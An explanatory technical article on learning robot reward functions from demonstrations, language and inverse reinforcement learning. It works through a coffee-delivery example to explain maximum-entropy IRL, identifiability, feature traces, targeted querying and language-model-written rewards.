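# Combining language, demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning to specify reward features for robots

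## How does a robot infer a reward from demonstrations?

Suppose a robot arm must carry a cup of coffee across a desk to the person who asked for it, and the shortest route passes over the keyboard of an open laptop. To choose a safer route, the robot's planning software needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the scene or to a whole route, with higher numbers for behaviour the person prefers. Few people could write such a rule. Reward learning is the part of robotics that tries to infer it from things people find easier, such as showing the robot a good route or telling it what went wrong.

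Some methods divide this work between language, demonstrations and a fitting procedure. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which introduced a system called FLEX, a person objects aloud to the coffee being near the laptop, and a language model (a model trained on text) turns the objection into a feature, a measurable property of the scene such as closeness to the laptop. The person also provides demonstrations, which are example routes that show what success looks like. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, then sets the weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts and in which direction. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) divides the work the same way, with demonstrations showing how to act and language specifying what is important. The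 fitting step is much older than the language models, and it works the same way regardless of who or what proposed the features.

### States, features and weights

A state is a snapshot of everything the robot's software tracks at one moment. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), it consists of the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. Hwang and colleagues describe their coffee scene with 19 numbers, covering the position and rotation of the arm's gripping end, the table, the laptop and a person. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 97 numbers for a similar scene. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through while doing the task. Peng and colleagues use trajectories of 21 states.

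Features boil these numbers down to the few quantities a person might care about. Write $\phi(s)$ for the list of feature values in state $s$ and $\theta$ for the list of weights. The reward of a state is the weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(s)$, and the reward of a trajectory $\tau$ adds up the rewards of its states:

$$R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\theta^\top\phi(s)=\theta^\top\Phi(\tau),\qquad \Phi(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s).$$

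The totals in $\Phi(\tau)$ are the trajectory's feature counts. A linear reward depends only on these counts, so two routes with the same counts get the same reward, however different they look. This is also why no choice of weights can make up for a feature missing from the list.

Suppose the arm can carry the coffee along three paths, and the robot measures two features of each, its length and its closeness to the laptop, both summed over the trajectory in arbitrary units. Path A goes straight over the laptop, B swings around it, and C takes a wide detour. A person guides the arm through the task ten times and mostly picks B.

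| Path | Length | Closeness to laptop | Times demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8 |
| C | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

Weights of (-1, 0) penalise only length, so path A is best. Weights of (0, -1) penalise only closeness, so C is best. With (-1, -1), the rewards for A, B and C are -2.0, -1.6 and -2.0, so the robot takes B. Planning uses given weights to find a path, while IRL works in reverse, starting with the paths people chose and finding weights that would explain those choices.

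A robot that infers a reward can handle new situations better than one that copies the demonstrated motions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate this with a driver crossing a city. A learner that only copies actions, such as turning right at a particular intersection, won't know what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. If it instead infers that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a new route. Similarly, a copied arm motion is of little use once somebody moves the laptop.

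### Matching feature counts

The authors of an early method for this problem noted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". In place of the reward itself, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed at the expert's average feature counts. (They discount later states, so that features seen sooner count for more; the robot-arm papers mostly use the plain sum.)

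Their argument takes one line. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's average counts and $\mu$ the robot's. For any weights $w$ of overall size at most 1, the gap between the expert's average reward and the robot's is

$$|w^\top\mu_E-w^\top\mu|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu_E-\mu\|\le\|\mu_E-\mu\|.$$

If the robot's average counts are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the expert's weights are, so the robot doesn't need to learn those weights.

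To bring the robot's counts close to the expert's, the algorithm starts a collection with an arbitrary behaviour. It then finds the weights under which the expert outscores every behaviour in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best behaviour for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$. At that point, some random mixture of the collected behaviours has counts close enough to the expert's.

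The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that the procedure need not recover the true reward. Feature matching can also leave the mixture of paths undetermined. In the coffee example, the demonstrated averages are 1.42 for length and 0.26 for closeness. With three paths and two features, exactly one mixture produces these averages: A a tenth of the time, B eight tenths, and C a tenth. With a fourth path, infinitely many mixtures may produce them, and feature matching provides no basis for choosing one.

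### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a rule for choosing. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the demonstrated feature counts, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits to nothing beyond the match. When the robot's actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

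$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\Phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(\theta^\top\Phi(\tau')).$$

A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and $Z$ is the sum of these exponentials over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. A trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores 2.08 points more is eight times as likely. The formula assumes that demonstrators usually do what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes, with large mistakes rarer than small ones. This suits people guiding a heavy arm by hand better than assuming a perfect expert would.

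Fitting the weights now becomes ordinary statistics: choose the $\theta$ that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. For $N$ demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(\tau_i\mid\theta)=\theta^\top\bar\Phi-\log Z(\theta),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average of the demonstrated feature counts. Differentiating the first term gives $\bar\Phi$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the average feature counts that the current weights predict. So the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

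$$\nabla L(\theta)=\bar\Phi-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\Phi(\tau),$$

demonstrated counts minus expected counts. If the person's paths come closer to the laptop than the model predicts, the weight on closeness goes up; if they keep further away, it goes down. At the best fit the difference is zero, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the same equivalence between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood, and show that economists had arrived at nearly the same model by another road, in their work on how people make choices over time.

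When actions have predictable results, the likelihood has a single peak, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a lower one. When results are random, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 formula is only an approximation. According to Rawat and Rust, it is also biased towards risk, a problem that a later version of the method removed.

### The three paths, fitted

Both weights start at zero. Every path then has reward zero and probability one third, so the model predicts an average length of 4.4/3, or about 1.47, and an average closeness of 1.2/3, or 0.40. The demonstrations average 1.42 and 0.26. The gradient is therefore about (-0.05, -0.14), so both weights should fall, and the weight on closeness should fall faster.

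A full step in that direction gives weights of about (-0.05, -0.14). The probability of A drops to 0.31, while B and C tie at 0.34. The new gradient is about (-0.06, -0.12). Its length component has grown because the new penalty on closeness has moved some probability to C, the longest path, which raises the model's expected trip length further above the person's. Further steps adjust each weight in response to changes in the other until the gradient vanishes.

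It vanishes at about (-5.2, -5.2). There the rewards of A, B and C are -10.4, -8.3 and -10.4, B leads each of the others by 2.08, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the frequencies in the demonstrations. (An exact reproduction is a luxury of having so few paths. In general the fit matches the average counts and leaves the individual frequencies to fall where they may.)

The ratio of the two weights reflects how the person trades length against closeness, and their size reflects how consistently the person chooses by that trade-off. Here the ratio is one to one, so this person will accept one more unit of length to save one unit of closeness. That makes B better than A, because it adds 0.4 of length and saves 0.8 of closeness, and better than C, which would add another 0.6 of length to save only 0.2 more of closeness. Halving both weights leaves the trade-off the same, but the predicted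 chance of the demonstrator picking B is then only 59%.

If all ten demonstrations had been B, the averages would be B's own counts, (1.4, 0.2), and only a model that gives B probability 1 could match them. No finite weights do that, since an exponential is never zero. Weights of (-10, -10) give B a probability of 0.96, and weights of (-20, -20) give it 0.999. Each increase in magnitude fits slightly better, so the weights grow in magnitude without limit, and the fitting procedure infers an unlimited preference for B from ten identical demonstrations.

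The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Ziebart and colleagues point to a justification for penalising the absolute size of each weight. This penalty is equivalent to treating averages from a few demonstrations as uncertain and requiring the model to match them only approximately. With a penalty of 0.02 per unit of absolute weight subtracted from the average log-likelihood, the all-B fit stops at weights of about (-7.0, -7.4). B gets a probability of 0.90, and the expected length and closeness each differ from the demonstrated value by exactly 0.02.

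### When nobody can list the paths

Every step of that calculation summed over all trajectories, which is easy with three. Ziebart and colleagues had a road network around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 segments, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. They therefore used dynamic programming. Their algorithm first works backwards from the destination, computing and storing the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes onward from each point. It then works forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each segment under the model, which gives the expected feature counts. For speed, they also limited the comparison in their experiment to a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

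The data were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, cut into about 13,000 trips. The model used 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of each type of turn. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The best rival method, which assigns probabilities one turn at a time, reached just under 78%. The gain over rivals was small, but the model worked on real, untidy demonstrations.

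A robot arm is harder in one respect, because its joints move continuously, leaving no segments to store values for. Dividing each of the 97 numbers in Peng and colleagues' state into just ten levels would give $10^{97}$ states. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call $Z$ the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy approach and consider exact computation practical only in small, discrete problems. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the difficulty in almost the same words.

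So the robot samples. It draws $M$ trajectories from some distribution $q$ that it can generate from, and it corrects for having drawn some kinds of trajectory more often than others by giving each sample an importance weight:

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\Phi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)},\qquad \text{expected counts}\approx\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\Phi(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Peng and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both fit their rewards with importance sampling, which works only if the samples include the high-reward trajectories. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) warns that the estimate can have very high variance when the sampling distribution $q$ fails to cover some of them.

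In the coffee example, suppose the sampler draws A and C equally often and never produces B. At the correct weights of (-5.2, -5.2), where the true gradient is zero, the sampled estimate of the expected counts is (1.5, 0.5) and the estimated gradient is (-0.08, -0.24). The procedure therefore lowers both weights past their correct values. It never converges, because lowering both weights by another unit always raises the estimated log-likelihood by 0.32. Finn and colleagues found that, with small batches of samples, their objective frequently became unbounded unless they included the demonstrations among the samples. Doing so in the coffee example would put B back in the sum. They also kept improving $q$ during the fit by training the robot on the current reward and sampling from the resulting policy, which shifts the samples towards trajectories with high reward under the current estimate.

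Sampling also lets the method learn nonlinear rewards. Finn and colleagues use a neural network to compute the reward directly from the robot's state, and Hwang and colleagues use one that takes both the state and an instruction. The gradient has the same form as before, except that the reward's sensitivity to each network parameter replaces the feature counts. However, nobody can read the learned reward as "one unit of length for one unit of closeness".

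### Scoring the learned reward

Comparing learned weights with true ones is a poor test, since quite different weights can lead to the same path. Peng and colleagues and the FLEX paper instead score what the robot does. They fix a true reward in advance, let the robot learn its own from demonstrations, have it choose the trajectory that its learned reward ranks highest, and evaluate that trajectory under the true reward. Normalised reward rescales the outcome:

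$$\hat R=\frac{R-R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $R$ is the true reward of the robot's trajectory, and $R_{\text{best}}$ and $R_{\text{worst}}$ are those of the best and worst trajectories available. The best possible behaviour scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Doubling every true weight changes nothing.

Suppose the person's true weights are (-1, -2), so that closeness matters twice as much as length. The true rewards of A, B and C are then -3.0, -1.8 and -2.0, which normalise to 0, 1 and 0.83. A robot with the fitted weights (-5.2, -5.2) has the trade-off wrong but still picks B, so it gets a perfect score of 1. The same error could lower its score in another scene with different paths, so a score on new scenes is more informative than a score on the demonstrated one.

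The scale also depends on how bad the worst option is. If the scene includes a fourth path, D, that lingers over the laptop and has counts of (2.0, 2.0), its true reward of -6.0 becomes the new zero. Path A, which still carries the coffee straight over the keyboard, now scores 0.71, and C rises to 0.95. A normalised reward of 0.7 can therefore mean a decent route or one that nearly ruins the laptop, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of scenes.

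## What do demonstrations leave undecided?

The coffee example had a clear answer because length and closeness to the laptop vary separately across the three paths. Now suppose the person who wants the coffee always sits directly behind the laptop. A careful designer adds closeness to the person as a third feature, since people dislike having a hot cup pass near their face. In every demonstration this feature has the same value as closeness to the laptop: 1.0 for path A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C.

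If $c$ is the shared value, the two features together contribute

$$\theta_{\text{laptop}}\,c+\theta_{\text{person}}\,c=(\theta_{\text{laptop}}+\theta_{\text{person}})\,c,$$

so only the sum of the two weights affects any prediction. With the weight on length still at -5.2, the fit needs the other two to add up to -5.2. Weights of (-5.2, 0), (0, -5.2) and (-2.6, -2.6) on laptop and person all predict A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. So do weights of (5, -10.2), which would have the robot seek out laptops. Another thousand demonstrations at the same desk would pin down the sum more precisely and leave the split as open as before.

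Regularisation rules out (5, -10.2), but a penalty on absolute size is the same for the other three pairs. A penalty on squared size selects the even split. Plain gradient ascent from zero also reaches the even split, because both weights receive identical gradients at every step. The robot then has a definite answer, but it comes from the fitting procedure rather than from anything the person did.

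Next, somebody moves the laptop to the spot where path B used to swing around it. The person stays put. The weights that were indistinguishable now make different predictions:

| Path | Length | Closeness to laptop | Closeness to person | Probability under (-5.2, 0) | Under (0, -5.2) | Under (-2.6, -2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
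| C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose the person cares equally about length and the laptop and doesn't mind the cup coming near. The robot that put all the weight on the person takes B, which goes straight over the keyboard. Its normalised reward was 1 at the old desk and is 0 at the new one. The robot that split the weight evenly takes A, which is right for this person. But A would tie for the worst choice if the person minded the cup near their face and didn't care about the laptop.

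One demonstration in the rearranged scene helps more than the thousand at the old desk. If the person picks A, that choice is nearly ten times as likely under the laptop-only weights as under the person-only weights.

### Which rewards behaviour can identify

Feedback constrains reward weights through the feature differences between available paths. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat each piece of feedback from a perfectly consistent person as a constraint on the weights, $w^\top(\Phi(\tau^+)-\Phi(\tau^-))\ge 0$, where $\tau^+$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau^-$ an alternative. At the old desk, every such difference has equal entries for laptop and person, so shifting weight from one to the other never breaks a constraint. At the new desk, B minus A is +0.8 for the laptop and -0.8 for the person, so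 the same shift can break one. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity. Their teaching algorithm therefore chooses informative environments first, then feedback within them. With the same feedback budget, it produced rewards that worked better in unseen environments than those from uniform teaching.

More data does reduce error in the directions that the data can determine. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. But they measure that error by the curvature of the fitting loss. The loss is flat along the shift between laptop and person, so an error in that direction counts as zero and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

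The problem is worse without a list of features. It was already known that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for maximum-entropy experts, who act with some randomness, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a matrix condition for checking whether the environments differ enough. They also find that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features makes it easier to identify, and that fewer features make it easier still. Their theorem requires linearly independent features, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, and the laptop and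 the person at the old desk do not meet that requirement. If the reward is unrestricted and the scene includes something that changes regardless of what the robot does, such as the daylight, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward.

Demonstrations from an optimal expert also can't rule out a constant reward, because, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, it makes every behaviour optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study the set of all rewards that a group of imperfect demonstrators leaves possible. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set, but the constant reward stays in it. Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this problem because, under its model, a constant reward predicts A, B and C equally often, and eight B's in ten demonstrations are evidence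 against that.

Whether leftover ambiguity in the reward does harm depends on where the robot uses the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that most of the ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the environment where it learned. If actions have different consequences in a new environment, the learned reward can be practically unconstrained there. That result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which gives it more freedom than a weighted sum of a few state features. A short list of features therefore adds information about the reward, provided it is the right list.

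### Why raw state makes it worse

With three named features, the demonstrations at the old desk leave one direction undecided. Many more are undecided when a robot learns its reward directly from the raw state, usually with a neural network. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved trajectories. A flexible network can represent all of these rewards and countless mixtures of them. Ruling out the wrong ones takes many varied demonstrations, and a person has to guide the robot's arm through each one.

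Much of the raw state is also redundant. The fullest description that Bobu and colleagues tried had 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 21 joint coordinates, 63 entries describing the joints' rotations and 6 object coordinates. The 7 angles determine the next 84 numbers. Supplying those 84 anyway helped, since the network no longer had to work out the arm's geometry for itself. But numbers that move together also produce spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the demonstrations by accident and fail in new scenes. The networks often picked these up, so the team cut the state to 36 numbers, and in most experiments trained on positions alone or orientations alone. (Hwang and colleagues instead use language to mask the irrelevant numbers, and Peng and colleagues use a raw-state learner as a baseline for their language-based method.)

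### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier remedy, known as FERL, in which the person teaches a missing feature separately, before the robot learns how much it matters. To teach closeness to the laptop, they place the gripper directly above the laptop and draw the gripper away until the distance feels comfortable. This movement is a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the feature's value steadily falls. Unlike a demonstration, it doesn't have to accomplish the task, and the person doesn't have to give any numbers.

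A trace yields a lot of training data because every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network $\phi$ learns to predict these orderings using

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}},$$

which is the maximum-entropy formula with two options and with a feature in place of the reward. The formula tolerates an occasional wobble in the person's hand. A second term in the training loss pushes the starting points of all the traces towards one high value and their end points towards one low value, so that traces from different parts of the desk share a scale.

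The robot then has to learn the weight. In the online version, a person pushes the robot's arm during the task, and the robot finds that its existing features explain the push badly. It asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and uses the original push to update that weight. The 2022 paper added an offline version, in which the person teaches every feature from scratch and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights to those demonstrations.

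Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why this division should help. Demonstrations have to convey both what matters and how to trade it off, while traces convey only one thing. Traces also visit bad states, such as the air directly above a laptop, which good demonstrations avoid. Finally, a trace ranks individual states, whereas a demonstration gives information only about the total over a trajectory.

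The team tested FERL on a seven-joint JACO arm with six features, checking each learned feature at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. Height above the table and closeness to the laptop needed only about four traces each. A feature that penalised passing between two objects was harder to learn, and the network learned only its rough shape.

In the online test, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. One known feature, whether the cup was upright, had a true weight of zero, to test whether the methods would learn to ignore it. Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with maximum-entropy IRL, which used a neural network that received the raw positions and the known features. They chose the IRL demonstrations carefully, varying the start and goal positions, and gave IRL more data points overall. FERL's reward was still closer to the true one at every amount of data, from one trace to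 ten. The IRL reward did not improve consistently with more demonstrations.

In the offline test, FERL received 10 traces per feature plus 1, 2 or 3 demonstrations, while the comparison method received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The two methods produced equally good behaviour when the true reward depended only on height above the table. When it depended on two or three features, FERL produced better trajectories.

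Those traces came from experts. Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were noisier but still useful when the reward was missing only one feature. In that case, FERL beat the competing method, even though that method used expert demonstrations from the physical robot. When the whole reward relied on novice features, FERL had no reliable advantage. The competing method's better data may partly explain this, but the comparison also suggests that FERL can fail because errors in several taught features add up before the weights are fitted.

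Traces don't remove the need to vary the scene either. If the laptop never moves, a network can just as well learn "distance from this spot on the desk". To test closeness to a laptop in a new location, Bobu and colleagues had to collect training traces with the laptop in various positions, and they used 40 traces instead of 20. Closeness to the laptop was also one of the two features most affected by spurious correlations when the network received all 36 numbers. Traces are therefore a good way to define a feature that a person can physically act out, though each feature takes several movements. Something as abstract as comfort is harder to act out, and the study only asked people to teach features the experimenters described to them.

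### When the person neglects a feature

Even with a complete and correct list of features, demonstrations may not show how much each one matters if the demonstrator pays attention to only some of them. For example, it can be hard to guide a robot arm while keeping a cup level, avoiding obstacles and staying clear of a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses features that matter to the person but that the demonstrations don't show consistently. Its method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for these features, asks about them in words, and collects a few more demonstrations.

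Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a person is equally careful about everything. ASQ gives each feature its own rationality parameter $\beta_i$, which measures how reliably the demonstrations reflect the person's preference about it:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If this product is zero, either the person doesn't care about feature $i$ ($\theta_i=0$) or the person cares but wasn't attending to it ($\beta_i=0$), and we can't tell which from the demonstrations.

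In the original coffee scene, a person with true weights of (-5.2, -5.2) on length and closeness to the laptop might concentrate so hard on a short route that $\beta$ for closeness falls to zero. They would then choose A 88% of the time and B 11%. A person who attends to everything but doesn't care about laptops would choose each route at the same rates. Given enough demonstrations, ordinary IRL infers weights of (-5.2, 0) for both people, so the robot carries coffee over both keyboards.

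To find the features a demonstrator neglected, ASQ assumes that people keep a feature steady when they attend to it and let it drift when they don't. It computes each feature's variance across the demonstrations. Since a variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another, Merker and colleagues first simulate demonstrators for every possible subset of attended features. This gives two reference distributions of variance per feature, one for when demonstrators attend to it and one for when they don't. ASQ then uses Bayes' rule to score how likely each subset of features is to be the neglected one, and the robot asks about the most probable subset.

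Irrelevant features vary too, so the method filters them out before the variance check. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, is given a description of the task and judges for each feature whether a typical person would expect ignoring it to cause problems. If not, the feature is removed. This also keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature.

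Variance can mislead when features are linked. In the coffee scene, the expected variance of closeness is 0.064 when the person attends to both features, 0.067 when they attend only to length, and 0.19 when they attend to neither. The second value is low because someone who attends only to length keeps taking A, so closeness stays steady at a bad value. ASQ uses a feature's variance and not its average, so it would probably miss that this person ignores closeness. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated in practice.

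**Asking and refitting.** The question follows a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person then gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind. ASQ fits one set of weights $\theta$ to both batches of demonstrations. It sets $\beta$ low for the neglected feature and high for the rest in the original batch, and does the reverse in the new one.

The coffee example shows why this matters. Suppose the original batch is nine A's and a B, and that the person, now thinking only about the laptop, adds one B and two C's. Pooling all thirteen in ordinary IRL gives weights of about +0.75 on length and +2.3 on closeness, so the robot likes long routes, likes laptops even more, and takes A. With $\beta$ set to 1 for attended features and 0 for the others, the original batch alone determines the weight on length, at -5.7, and the new batch alone determines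 the weight on closeness, at -4.4. The robot takes B, which is what the person wanted. (Merker and colleagues tune the high and low values on held-out simulated data instead of using 1 and 0.)

### How well asking works

In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The four features were distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, followed by up to five more in answer to the robot's questions. ASQ recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than methods that asked about random features, and it did nearly as well as a version that was told which features had been neglected. When two features were neglected at once, its lead depended on which two. When the neglected feature was height, the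 robot scored well from the start, because trajectories that did well on the other three features happened to do well on height too. Adding four distractors (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) did not change the overall results, because the language model's filter removed them.

When asked about one feature, the simulated people ignored all the others, as the refitting step assumes. Merker and colleagues call this conservative, because a real person would probably still pay some attention to the other features and give richer demonstrations. But the match with the assumption also makes the simulation a favorable test of the reweighting.

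In their user study, each of 12 participants gave demonstrations to a real Franka arm under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first performed the task with its current reward to show the participant what went wrong. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from the person and distance from the laptop. The team combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations, refitted the reward and measured the change in normalised reward.

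| Condition | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.021 |
| Unguided | -0.018 |
| Rollout | -0.016 |

Explanations had a small but statistically significant advantage. Naming the feature improved the robot's performance by about 2% of the range between the worst trajectory and the best. Without an explanation, the extra demonstrations made the robot perform slightly worse.

Most of that advantage seems to come from the refitting. The main comparison applied the special weighting only in the explanation condition, on the grounds that the robot had a basis for assuming what the participant was attending to only in that condition. Without the weighting, the same explained demonstrations changed the score by -0.017, much like the other two conditions. With the weighting applied everywhere, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were no longer significant.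 The evidence that the question helps the robot interpret the next demonstrations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the demonstrations themselves more useful.

Two design choices also made the task easier than it would be in a home. First, the explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when the variance check picks the wrong one. Second, the experimenters told participants all four objectives at the start and repeated them before each condition. This gave everyone a reason to care about the neglected feature, which isolates the effect of directing attention, but it also meant that no participant was truly indifferent. The simulations don't test this case either, because their demonstrators were indifferent only to the distractors, which the filter removed before the robot asked anything. ASQ is meant to tell indifference from inattention,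 and its ability to do so remains largely untested.

Most participants said that they had emphasised the feature the robot asked about, whereas after watching a rollout they often misidentified the problem. They also took less care with other features. When the robot asked about distance from the person, the spread between participants in distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as in the unguided condition. Explanations did not significantly reduce reported workload. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred rollouts said that it was easier to fix an existing path than to invent a new one.

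Participants interpreted the phrase "distance to the laptop" differently. Some demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer to the laptop than in their demonstrations without the explanation, while others kept it as far away as they could. Compared with the unguided condition, the average distance barely changed, but the spread between participants more than doubled. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the name of the feature.

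## Why not let a language model write the whole reward?

A language model that can name closeness to the laptop as a feature can also assign it a weight. Suppose the person types that they want their coffee soon but not over the laptop, and the model writes a line of code that penalises length and closeness equally. This reward has weights of (-1, -1), so the robot takes path B without anyone having to guide its arm.

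The weights don't have to be exact, either. With a weight of -1 on length and $-k$ on closeness, B beats A when $k$ is above 0.5 and beats C when $k$ is below 3, so with any guess in that range the robot delivers the coffee safely. With a guess of 0.4, it carries the cup over the keyboard. A mistake about units can have the same effect. If the software records length in units a hundred times smaller than the weights were chosen for, the robot picks A with weights of (-1, -1).

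### From judging behaviour to writing code

During 2023, researchers gave language models more and more of the work of specifying rewards. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as a judge. GPT-3 read descriptions of what the user wanted and what a learning agent had just done, then answered yes or no, which became a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers tested this on games, not robots. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, agents trained this way matched the requested negotiating style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward and 33% for agents whose reward came from a small model trained on the same three examples given to GPT-3. But a yes or no can't express how much extra length to accept for a given gain in safety, which Kwon and colleagues list as a limitation.

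Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 choose actual weights. Their reward is a sum of penalties,

$$R(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big),$$

where $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from some target $\psi_i$, such as a desired body height, $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the weight. People wrote the list of possible terms. GPT-4 first expanded the user's instruction into a detailed description of the motion, then wrote code that set the targets and the weights. Planning software found a matching motion in real time, so the user could watch and ask for changes. Four instructions were enough to get a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk.

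Yu and colleagues' system handled 90% of 17 tasks on two simulated robots, against 50% for a method that limited the language model to calling prewritten skills. So a language model can write usable reward weights without demonstrations. Most of these tasks had a clear test of success, such as keeping an object above 0.4 metres for a second. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a request like "walk gracefully" would be harder, because the behaviour is difficult to describe in words.

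### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did away with the prewritten terms. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed, and wrote the reward as free-form Python. Eureka then improves the program in a loop:

1. The language model writes 16 candidate reward programs.
2. Each program trains a policy, the rule that chooses the robot's actions, by trial and error in simulation.
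3. A fitness function, which is a separate measure of success at the task, scores each policy.
4. The best program goes back to the language model with a log of how the fitness score and each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes 16 revisions.

Each run produces 80 programs over five rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task. In one program for turning an object in a robot hand, the total reward is 0.5 times a rotation reward plus 0.3 times a distance reward minus 0.2 times a penalty on spinning speed. GPT-4 wrote the features and the weights together and could change either between rounds.

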